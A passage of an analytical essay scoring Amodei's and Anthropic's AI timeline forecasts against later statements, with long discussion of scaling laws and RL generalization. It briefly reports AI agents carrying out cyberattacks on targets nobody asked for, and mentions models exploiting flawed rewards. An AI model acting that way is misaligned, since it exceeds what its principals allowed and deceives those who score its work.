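| March 2025, Anthropic submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 or later | No deadline to miss |
| March 2025, same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | By 20 January 2029 | Open |
| January 2026, World Economic Forum | 2026–27 won't be "that far off"; "a few years" at most | Roughly 2029 | Open |
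| January 2026, Amodei | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | January 2027 or later | No deadline to miss |
| February 2026, The American Bazaar | "only a small number of years", for a lower standard | Not stated | Open |
| June 2026, Amodei | "likely" if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 | Open |

### How an earliest date became an expected one

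"As early as 2026" gives only the earliest date, so someone could agree with it and still think 2035 more likely. Five months later, an Anthropic blog post attributed a much stronger claim to the same essay: "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", the company said, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027."

Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and warned that it could take much longer. He mentioned 2027 only in his definition of powerful AI, as roughly when computer clusters would be large enough to run millions of copies. The blog post presented the 2026 possibility as an expectation, narrowed the timing to a few months and left out his warning.

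The formal submission was more careful about the date. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is still only the earliest date, and cited the essay for a fuller discussion. But on the first page it also told the White House, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which sets a deadline of January 2029. Anthropic therefore made a firm prediction in both documents, but the deadline in the submission was almost two years later.

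Greenblatt treated the blog's wording as Anthropic's official forecast. He wrote for Redwood Research that Anthropic was the only AI company he knew of with official dates for AGI, and that Jack Clark, another of its co-founders, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt also noticed the shifting language. He thought "we expect" sounded like a chance above 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" sounded more like one above 25%, and he settled on about 50%.

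Amodei has since described his 2024 sentence in two ways. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he introduced "as little as 1–2 years away" with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". This wording keeps the original hedge but counts the years from 2026. Less than three weeks later, he told Patel that in the 2024 essay "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027."

He remembered the old forecast as bolder than it was, even though a more cautious version would have been easier to defend. The most likely explanation is that he did expect powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 but was more cautious in print. Consistent with this, he told Fridman that models had gone from high school level to undergraduate level to the start of PhD level in successive years, and that extending the trend would lead to 2026 or 2027. He allowed that powerful AI could take a century, but thought that "we are rapidly running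 out of truly convincing blockers". It is therefore fair to hold him to 2026 or 2027 as his best guess, though not as a promise.

Other people have also made his wording sound more certain. At Davos the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, recalled him saying in Paris that "we'll have a model" at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's written statement included the word "possibly". He didn't correct her, and he may have been blunter in the Paris conversation, which she had also moderated.

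### The standard moved as well as the date

The White House advice describes a less capable system than the essay does. Anthropic listed four properties and left out the millions of copies, their speed and their ability to cooperate. It also required only that the AI be able to use a computer as a remote worker does, whereas Amodei had required more skill than the most capable humans have. The Paris statement used the phrase "highly intelligent people" instead of "geniuses".

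Amodei lowered the standard much further in India, where he described the country of geniuses as AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things". Someone who has taken a good undergraduate course in chemistry is better at it than most people, but still far from winning a Nobel Prize. He was probably simplifying for an audience of delegates, since he said that the world was "increasingly close" to the same country of geniuses he had always described. Taken literally, the speech implies a later arrival than he had just forecast to Patel, because if AI still needed "a small number of years" to pass most humans, it should need longer to pass the best ones.

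When the dates arrive, a company could claim success under one of the loose versions. Greenblatt considered whether "powerful AI" might cover a range of abilities, and whether the prediction might refer only to the bottom of that range. He thought this would make Anthropic's public statements pretty misleading, because its advice to the White House follows the essay so closely. The essay's definition is the fair standard for every date in the table except the one given in India.

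### What he has said since June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described his forecast as "likely" by a near date, which he had avoided doing in his two earlier essays. The forecast depends on the scaling laws continuing, but he wrote that they had more than a decade of evidence behind them, so he evidently didn't consider this condition much of an obstacle.

By September he was writing mainly about the speed of progress. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and the title of a clip from the interview has him admitting that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. In February he had told Patel that the technology had moved about as he expected, give or take a year or two. If progress after that was faster than he expected, his best guess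 for the country of geniuses should have moved to an earlier date.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* contains an indirect sign that it did. Amodei wrote there that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In his 2024 essay, a "5-10 year clock" started only when powerful AI arrived. If he was still using that clock, he was writing as though powerful AI had arrived or was about to, and the cures would come between 2031 and 2036. The 2024 essay would have given the same dates for an arrival in 2026. However, he may just have reused a familiar phrase, and a one-year delay would not be noticeable in a range that wide.

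The same essay contains a much nearer forecast. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027. If no such attack happens in 2027, that won't show he was wrong, because he forecast only that a swarm could do this, and he hoped that better safeguards would prevent it.

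In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". His definition of the milestone requires AI to surpass humans in most fields, so he was describing AI that is approaching it but hasn't reached it.

### Whether the date has slipped

The answer depends on whether his dates mark the earliest time powerful AI could arrive, his best guess, or the time by which he is almost certain it will have arrived:

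| Meaning of the date | 2024–25 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible arrival | 2026 | January 2027 | Up to a year later |
| Best guess | About the end of 2026 | February 2028 or February 2029 | 14 to 26 months later |
| Almost certain arrival | End of 2030 | End of 2035, or February 2036 | About five years later |

In 2024 Amodei named 2026 as the earliest year powerful AI might arrive. He would have had to move that date once the year had passed, but in January 2026 he could still have said that powerful AI might be months away. Instead he said "as little as 1–2 years", which ruled out most of 2026.

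Amodei's best guess has moved later. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI around the end of 2026, about 22 months away. In February 2026, Amodei put even odds on its arrival within two years, or perhaps three. The expected wait had not shortened after eleven months, though on the original schedule it would have fallen to about 11 months.

That comparison is probably too harsh, because it depends on reading "we expect" as even odds. It also leaves out Amodei's own comment on the "2026, maybe 2027" forecast from his essay. After recalling it, he told Patel, "Again, that is my hunch," using the present tense as if his view had not changed. A window of one to two years from February 2026 covers most of 2027 and the first weeks of 2028, so the two statements nearly agree, except that 2027 had moved from his fallback to the main candidate.

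He said "a year or two" again in June, four months after the interview. The phrase is too approximate to show whether he had pushed his forecast back by those four months, as a literal reading would imply. If he is still saying it at the end of 2027, the pattern will be hard to excuse, because a forecast that always stays a year or two away never comes true.

His descriptions of the models also suggest that progress outside software in 2025 was slower than the trend behind his forecast of 2026 or 2027. In November 2024 he told Fridman that the models were "starting to get to PhD level", after being at undergraduate level a year earlier and high school level the year before that. At one level a year, they should have been past the beginning of a PhD by February 2026, but he told Patel that month that they were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and had gone further only in code.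 The comparison is rough, because the second description added professional work, and he had warned Fridman that people could quibble with the levels.

The date by which Amodei was almost certain seems to have slipped the most, but the evidence for that slip is weaker than for the others. "Almost certainly no later than 2030" is a bolder claim than 90% within ten years. However, he gave the 90% figure in answer to a question about ten years, and 90% by 2036 is compatible with a high probability for 2030. At Davos he had found it "very hard" to see how powerful AI could take longer than a few years, and he told Patel he had "very high conviction" about a similar period. Neither remark suggests that he had given up on 2030.

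His forecast conflicts more sharply with Anthropic's submission to the White House, which said that powerful AI "will be built" by January 2029. The longer version of his hunch gives about even odds by February 2029. The shorter version gives about 65% by then, assuming the same steady yearly chance used earlier to test his odds. Both chances are too low to justify an unhedged "will", so either his confidence fell in eleven months or the company overstated it to the government.

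Amodei's forecast date has probably slipped by about a year since 2024. That is within the "year or two" of error he allowed himself, and small for a forecast that many people considered absurdly early. A further slip would be harder to interpret if the industry slows down on purpose, as he now wants.

Anthropic's blog forecast is in more trouble than his own. Greenblatt reasoned that a company with even odds on early 2027 must spread them over time, and presumably gave more than a 25% chance to an arrival before October 2026. October came with no country of geniuses that anyone outside the companies knew about. If the company began with 25% before October and another 25% between October and July 2027, the chance that it is right should now be

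0.25 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 33%.

That isn't a refutation, and Greenblatt himself warned against reading too much into one failed 50% forecast. He gave Anthropic some credit for publishing a date, but he wanted intermediate predictions so that people could tell before mid-2027 whether the company was on course. He also thought it very important for anyone who had made the forecast to admit it was wrong if it failed.

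### An hour with a well-educated person

Amodei's forecasts of smaller, nearer-term advances are easier to score. In August 2023, Patel asked when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" after an hour or so of conversation "could happen in two or three years", or between August 2025 and August 2026, unless companies or governments slowed the work for safety.

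In February 2026 Patel told Amodei, "You were right." Neither man cited a test in which judges talked to a model for an hour, so they were judging from their own experience of the models. Their judgment is still reasonable, and Patel had no motive to be generous, since he raised the forecast to complain about it. He said he felt "spiritually" unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

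In 2023, Amodei had warned Patel that the conversational threshold might not be the point where models take over most AI research or "seriously change how the economy works". When Patel asked how a model could pass for an educated person and still not replace one, Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that an AI company needs something that can speed up its thousand best experts, which takes far more skill than a person of average ability has. The second was what he called "mysterious frictions". A chatbot might in principle do everything a customer service department does, he said, but someone still has to work out how to fit it into the department.

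The forecast and its warning were both right. But Patel's disappointment has some basis in the 2023 conversation. A few minutes before the forecast, Amodei had listed several more serious thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and AI reaching the economic productivity of an average person. He suspected that they would "all come within a few years". Patel didn't bring up this bolder prediction in 2026. He was still paying people to edit his videos that February, and by August three years had passed since the prediction. It is running late, but it hasn't failed yet because "a few years" could stretch to 2028.

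Patel also stated the old forecast more firmly than Amodei had. Amodei had said that such a model "could happen", but in Patel's version Amodei had said, "We should expect systems" that are hard to tell apart from a well-educated person. Because the forecast came true, nobody had a reason to object to the change.

The success is weaker evidence for the country of geniuses forecast than it seems. Sounding educated for an hour requires breadth, fluency and a decent memory for the conversation, which language models were already acquiring from pre-training in 2023. The country of geniuses has to meet a far higher standard. The 2023 forecast shows that Amodei could predict the near-term progress of a skill that was already improving quickly. His warning about frictions is at least as impressive, because it went against the excitement of the time and his own commercial interest.

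### Help with biological weapons

A week before the 2023 interview, Amodei had told the US Senate that models were two to three years away from potentially enabling large-scale bioterrorism. This forecast had better evidence behind it than most of his others. Anthropic had spent about six months with experts on biological attacks, going through every step an attacker would need. Some steps were easy to find on Google, but others depended on knowledge that was scattered across textbooks or never written down, such as how to tell why a laboratory procedure had failed. Models usually couldn't supply these harder steps, but each generation did better than the last.

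He told Patel there was a "substantial risk" of reaching the danger point in that time, and that the odds "could be 50-50". That period ended in the summer of 2026.

The trend went the way he expected. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model's ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. But in June 2026, when the forecast period was almost over, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that had just become undeniable. By his own account, the danger he had described to the Senate was near but hadn't fully arrived. Since he had given it even odds, this is barely a miss. As with his main forecast, he was right about the direction and perhaps a little early.

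### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In 2025 Amodei began warning that AI could disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Colorado television station KRDO carried a CNN report on his interview with Anderson Cooper under the heading "White-collar, entry-level jobs are in danger". In January 2026 he said AI could replace half of these jobs "in the next 1-5 years", according to the financial platform LongPort.

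The five-year window had moved, since five years from 2025 ends in 2030 and five years from January 2026 ends in January 2031. The verb also matters, because AI can disrupt a job by changing what a new graduate does all day, without anyone losing work, whereas replacing the job means the graduate isn't hired. "Could" allows for neither to happen, so almost any outcome would fit the weakest reading of the forecast. The strongest reading is that half of a large class of jobs disappears by 2030, which would be obvious if it happened.

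The early end of the window has passed without anything on that scale. In June 2026 Amodei still described "significant enduring job loss" as "a decent possibility" and considered what governments should do "if" the displacement turned out to be large. He wouldn't have put it that way if he thought half of entry-level office jobs had already gone. He also said he had issued the warning to give policymakers and companies time to adapt, and that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom". The warning is hard to score as a forecast because it could succeed by preventing the losses it predicted.

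Better statistics would make the forecast easier to judge, and Amodei asked governments to track job displacement more closely because they have data that Anthropic lacks. Anthropic's Economic Index records which tasks people use Claude for and whether it helps them or does the work itself, but not how many people employers decided not to hire. The CNN report cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 41% of employers planned to cut staff by 2030 because of AI. The survey counted an employer planning to cut one job the same as one planning to cut thousands, so the 41% can't be compared directly with Amodei's 50%. The report also mentioned experts who expect AI to automate particular tasks and leave most jobs in place. Amodei's forecast could still come true by 2030, and for now it is too vague to be proven wrong.

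### A billion-dollar company with one employee

Amodei also predicted in 2025 that the first billion-dollar company with a single employee would appear in 2026, a year with less than four weeks left. This is one of his most precise forecasts because it gives a dollar amount, a headcount and a year.

In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had "predicted that AI will enable single individuals to create billion-dollar companies", but he left out the year he had forecast. As evidence he offered "teams of only a few people" that had built businesses with "hundreds of millions in revenue". He would surely have mentioned a one-person company that qualified if he had known of one, so the forecast had probably not come true by June.

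The examples he did give come close to meeting the forecast. "Billion-dollar company" usually refers to a company's valuation, and one with $300 million in annual revenue would reach a billion at a little over three times revenue, a modest multiple for a fast-growing software business. Some of those small teams may therefore already have met the billion-dollar part of the forecast.

Getting from a few people to one is harder than it sounds, because a founder alone has to trust AI with work that colleagues could otherwise cover, such as keeping the accounts or handling a server failure overnight. The prediction therefore depends largely on how much responsibility people will give to AI, which tends to lag behind what it can do. If no such company has appeared by 31 December, Amodei will have missed the date, probably for the reason he gave Patel in 2023 for doubting that a fluent chatbot would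 quickly change the economy.

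## Why he expects more training to be enough

Amodei's dates have moved since 2024, but they rest on a theory he set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed it. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little, and that AI improves when developers supply more of a few basic ingredients. If that is right, developers can produce the country of geniuses by scaling up what they already do, without a conceptual breakthrough.

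### The seven factors

Amodei thought he had listed seven ingredients, and he gave them to Patel from memory:

1. The raw amount of compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and its distribution, which has to be broad.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective function, meaning the goal that training pushes a model toward, that can "scale to the moon". Predicting the next word is one, and reaching a goal in RL is another.
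6. Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which keeps the training calculations stable, so that extra compute isn't wasted.

Amodei gave Patel a different list in 2023. It included model size but not the length of training. It also included symmetries, meaning that a network's design should suit the structure of its data, and he had forgotten the seventh factor. He said there could have been five or nine, because he had only wanted to give a sense of what matters. At that point he had shown the document to a few people but hadn't published it, so outsiders couldn't compare his memory with the original.

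Symmetries leave some room for good ideas. Amodei's example was the LSTM, an older network that has trouble using much earlier text. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, can use all of it. In his view, the transformer removed an obstacle that had kept compute from working, rather than making compute more powerful.

This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because Amodei can describe any successful new technique as the removal of an obstacle. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data allowed the company to match its older Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the compute. Most people would call that cleverness, but Amodei could describe it as removing obstacles. The forecast depends only on a narrower, testable claim that developers can reach the country of geniuses by improving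 and enlarging the kinds of training they already use.

### What ten times more compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on part of the hypothesis. The team, which included Amodei, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly and low when it predicts well. When compute was the only limit, loss followed a power law, where C is compute and K is a constant:

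L = (K / C)^0.050

Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute. Amodei put the growth of compute at threefold a year. If training runs grow at that rate, they will use between 3 and 27 times more compute after the one to three years of his forecast, which would lower the loss by between 5% and 15%.

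A small drop in loss can bring a new ability. Amodei suggested in 2023 that models learn the common patterns of language first, such as parts of speech, and then subtler and rarer ones, so each tenfold increase in scale captures a bit more. He admitted that this explanation was loose and that nobody really knew why the gains were so smooth. He also said that loss is easy to predict but particular abilities are not, just as average weather is easier to predict than the weather on one day. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to estimate the next model's loss, but not to predict when a model will match a Nobel-winning biologist.

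The curve must also flatten before the loss reaches zero, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, though they saw no sign of it flattening. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats scaling laws as descriptions that may not hold outside the range researchers have measured. Some minimum is unavoidable, since even a perfect model couldn't predict exactly which word a writer will choose next.

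### Whether reinforcement learning scales in the same way

Developers now rely heavily on RL, so Amodei's argument requires the same regularity in RL. He told Patel that Anthropic saw it on many kinds of RL task, but he gave no figures. He also cited other companies' published results, in which a model's score on mathematics contests was "log-linear in how long we've trained it".

When Patel said that RL had no publicly known scaling law, he was already out of date. Four months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had described more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They trained models mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and fitted this curve to the share of new problems that the models solved:

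R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. That supports Amodei's claim that gains from RL are regular. But this curve is S-shaped and levels off at A, whereas log-linear gains continue for as long as compute keeps growing.

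A model's gains can level off quite suddenly. In the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, B was about 2. At that value, a model that has made half of its possible gain reaches 99% of it with ten times more compute, and the next tenfold increase adds less than 1% of the possible gain.

The ceiling depends on the model and method, though. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by making the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precise, the sort of numerical detail Amodei had put on his list. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Developers can therefore keep improving their models after one run levels off, if they have something else to scale up.

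More pre-training may make RL more effective. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games, then applied RL to chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. Models with more pre-training performed better at the start of RL and improved faster during it. The team found the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. This fits Amodei's description of RL as a second phase on top of pre-training.

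An S-curve and a log-linear gain can look the same for a long time, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and found that they fit about equally well. They then continued the runs until compute had nearly doubled. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Amodei may therefore have described Anthropic's results accurately without knowing how long the log-linear gains will continue. Two months after the interview, Meta published similar results, with log-linear gains on training tasks and smooth gains on tasks the model hadn't seen, but those results don't show how long the gains will continue either.

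It is also unclear how many kinds of task behave this well. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied agents that learn to play two video games, and predicted the results of runs up to a hundred times larger than those they had measured. In one game, Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points of Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess. On the usual Elo scale, the better-trained agent would outscore the other about 78% of the time. The researchers needed Elo because the raw game score didn't follow a predictable curve. Even with Elo, the best model size in Craftax didn't grow steadily with compute, and the researchers argued against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment.

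### The price of a log-linear gain

Performance can rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute and still rise too slowly to be useful. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord agreed in November 2025 that gains from RL were roughly log-linear and calculated how much compute they required. He used charts that OpenAI had released for o1 and o3, models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer. On AIME, a mathematics contest, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Giving the model a hundred times more compute to reason with raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord calculated that a developer would need about 10,000 times more training compute to get that larger gain from RL.

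The early gains were cheap because RL began as a tiny part of the training budget. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, an increase of 9%. Once the two cost the same, that step raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought that the Grok 4 model from Elon Musk's company xAI had already reached that point and that other developers weren't far behind. He roughly estimated that RL would need a millionfold increase to deliver an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At threefold growth a year, that takes

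log 1,000,000 / log 3 ≈ 12.6 years,

which is longer than Amodei's ten-year forecast allows.

This is less of a problem if methods improve or progress also comes from sources other than RL. Amodei told Patel that pre-training was still producing gains, and the larger model in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues got much more out of the same RL compute. Developers can also let models think longer, although Ord points out that someone then has to pay for the extra compute on every use. Ord's slope comes from one company's results on one contest, and he expected that RL might still deliver another jump or two.

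Ord concluded that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. A year later, as Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders don't know how much of that model's skill came from RL, so the proof doesn't refute Ord's arithmetic. But progress didn't stall when he expected the easy gains to run out.

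### From trained tasks to untrained ones

Developers can't build a practice task for every job in the economy, so Amodei's argument depends on models applying what they learn to tasks outside their training. He expects this because he watched it happen in pre-training. As he remembered it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow set of literary text, much of it fan fiction, and getting better at that text didn't make the model much better at other kinds. The company trained GPT-2 on a far broader range of web pages, collected by following links on Reddit, and the model began to generalize. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern. It was doing linear regression, though not very well, without having seen that exact problem before.

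He thinks RL is going through the same change. It began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies were paying for environments that teach a model to use the office chat program Slack if models would soon learn such skills while working. Amodei said he couldn't speak for other companies, but that Anthropic wants a broad range of tasks so that the model generalizes, and isn't trying to teach it every skill.

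Published measurements support the pre-training half of the analogy. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web text and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other collections. The models did somewhat worse on these than on web text, by a roughly constant amount, but improved at about the same rate on both.

The results for RL are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved and the other got worse. When the team added programming problems to the Qwen model's training, its coding improved, but not all of its other abilities did. Amodei could reply that training on one or two subjects is still the GPT-1 stage of RL.

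A more basic difference is that OpenAI could broaden GPT-2's training just by collecting more text, while in RL every new task needs its own scoring. Developers are most likely to leave out tasks that are hard to score, which are the ones Amodei is least sure about.

### Sutton's objection

Patel also raised an objection that he attributed, with some hesitation, to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes much the same case for scale as Amodei's document, but according to Patel, Sutton doesn't think language models are the right thing to scale. The objection is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or a custom-built environment to learn Excel. Language models do need these things, so they probably lack that core.

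Amodei agreed that there was "a genuine puzzle here" but guessed that it doesn't matter. In 2023 he had estimated that a person sees hundreds of millions of words by age 18, while models train on hundreds of billions to trillions. He was skeptical of biological analogies then, but in 2026 he used one to explain the gap. He said that a person is born with a brain already wired by evolution, whereas a model starts from random weights, so training has to do some of evolution's work as well. He placed pre-training and RL between evolution and human learning, and learning within the context window between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

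If he is right, comparing a training run with a childhood is unfair to the model, because it leaves out the evolution that came before the child was born. But people inherit the results of evolution through the genome, which has about three billion letters and would fit in 750 megabytes. Kaplan and colleagues had 96 gigabytes of text, more than a hundred times as much, and that is small by today's standards. A genome can't hold much knowledge of the world, so a lot of what people inherit must be an efficient way of learning, which Sutton, as Patel presents him, thinks the models lack.

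Amodei gave a more practical defense in 2023, arguing that what the models can do matters more than how they compare with a brain. An inefficient method can still reach the goal if developers can afford it. Inefficiency hurts most where examples are scarce, because they come from one person's job or because nobody can produce thousands of scored attempts.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Amodei's one fundamental doubt about the next ten years was over tasks that nobody can easily verify. His three examples are hard to verify for different reasons. A mission to Mars has a clear result, but it comes years later and at enormous cost, so a model can't practice on thousands of real missions. A discovery like CRISPR may look unimportant for decades. A novel can't be given a definite score because good readers disagree.

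Patel thought this emphasis on verification showed that Amodei lacked faith in generalization. Amodei replied that generalization was the reason he was almost sure of success, but he offered no measurement of how well skills carry over from verifiable tasks to other tasks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured something close to this. They trained copies of a small model, with four billion parameters, using the same RL method and the same number of prompts each time. One copy practiced on mathematics problems with an automatic check. Another practiced on open-ended chat requests, and a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored its responses. The researchers also tested General-Reasoner, an existing model whose developers had used 46 times as many questions, all with known answers. In the two tests of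 open-ended conversation, the score is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to another model's:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

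Amodei was right that skills carry over. Training on mathematics alone gave the model 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval that chat training gave it, and 71% on Arena-Hard. But General-Reasoner used far more checkable questions and did hardly any better. This looks a lot like the disappointing outcome he described to Patel, in which models master verifiable tasks but only partly master the rest. However, the experiment was small, another language model judged the answers, and it tested chat answers, which are very different from novels.

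Chat training also improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, which suggests that developers could also improve performance on hard-to-verify tasks by rewarding the model directly for work that people like. Amodei's list allows for this, since he counts subjective rewards as a form of the RL objective. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that such rewards are only as good as the people judging the work, because non-experts can't certify expert writing, let alone superhuman writing. A model can also learn to exploit a flawed reward, for example by writing longer answers.

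Whether a computer or a person checks a model's work matters more for the country of geniuses than for an ordinary assistant. A computer can confirm a proof that no person could have found. People can recognize a better novel than they could write, so a model trained on their ratings can become a better writer than they are, but only as far as they can tell which writing is better.

Researchers are trying to get around this. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) introduces SpyRL, a method that turns writing into a detection game. Players vote on one another's identity, and the score depends on the votes, so nobody has to grade the prose. SpyRL beat the original model and two other training methods on every aspect of creative writing tested. That improvement is still far short of the "extremely good novels" in Amodei's definition.

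### Mathematics and biology in late 2026

In 2023 Amodei said models were only starting to prove fairly simple theorems and sometimes made "really dumb mistakes". By late 2026 AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers could check. His confidence about verifiable tasks now looks justified.

The proofs are weaker evidence about other subjects, because mathematics is close to ideal for automatic scoring. They are still some evidence, since a checker can approve a finished proof but can't identify which half-formed ideas are worth pursuing, so a model that finds a long and difficult proof must have some judgment of its own. But people had recognized these problems as important long before AI solved them, and no computer can check which questions deserve a century of work.

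Biology offered a more direct test, since CRISPR was one of Amodei's examples. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Its function was still unknown in early October, when Hunt (2026) described the dispute over who had found it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found essentially the same system and shared its unpublished findings with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its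 own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times.

If Claude reached the result independently, it identified something that specialists also considered worth studying, which is impressive even if they found it first. If people pointed the agents in the right direction, the agents mainly carried out a very large search, which is much closer to a verifiable task. In either case, nobody had shown that Claude's system was useful for anything, so the finding resembles only the beginning of the CRISPR story, when biologists had noticed the pattern in bacterial DNA but didn't yet know they could use it to edit genes.

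A lot of biology can be verified, though more slowly than mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Claude designing minibinders, small proteins meant to bind tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. A laboratory can measure whether a minibinder binds, so in principle a developer could use the results to train a model. The more of science researchers can test this way, the less Amodei has to rely on generalization. But the laboratory can't measure whether the target was worth choosing, so a model that chooses its own targets gets no score for that choice.

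## Whether AI must learn on the job

A model can be highly skilled and still lack any knowledge of the person or company it works for. Patel's main objection to the forecast is that people pick up this knowledge at work and language models don't. He gave his video editors as an example because he can judge their work himself. Over many months, the editors learn what his audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs to make. He asked Amodei when a model could pick up the same skill "on the job on the fly".

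### What an editor learns in six months

Patel made the full argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him draft essays. These are short text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. It bothered him more that they didn't improve with practice, as an editor would.

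Dwarkesh Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because a player has to blow, listen and adjust.

Patel had seen models learn within a single session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended.

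Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI editor would understand his preferences as well as a person would after six months on the job. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was that the "country of geniuses" would arrive in one to three years.

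Patel (2025) argues in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to train them on Excel and web browsers in advance, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. But advance training would not be pointless just because models could learn on the job. People learn on the job and still go to school first, and a model that learned only moderately well at work would benefit from already knowing Excel.

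### Broad knowledge and private taste

Amodei thinks that broad training may make much of this on-the-job learning unnecessary. He told Patel that a pre-trained model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics, and that this knowledge alone might make models "better at everything".

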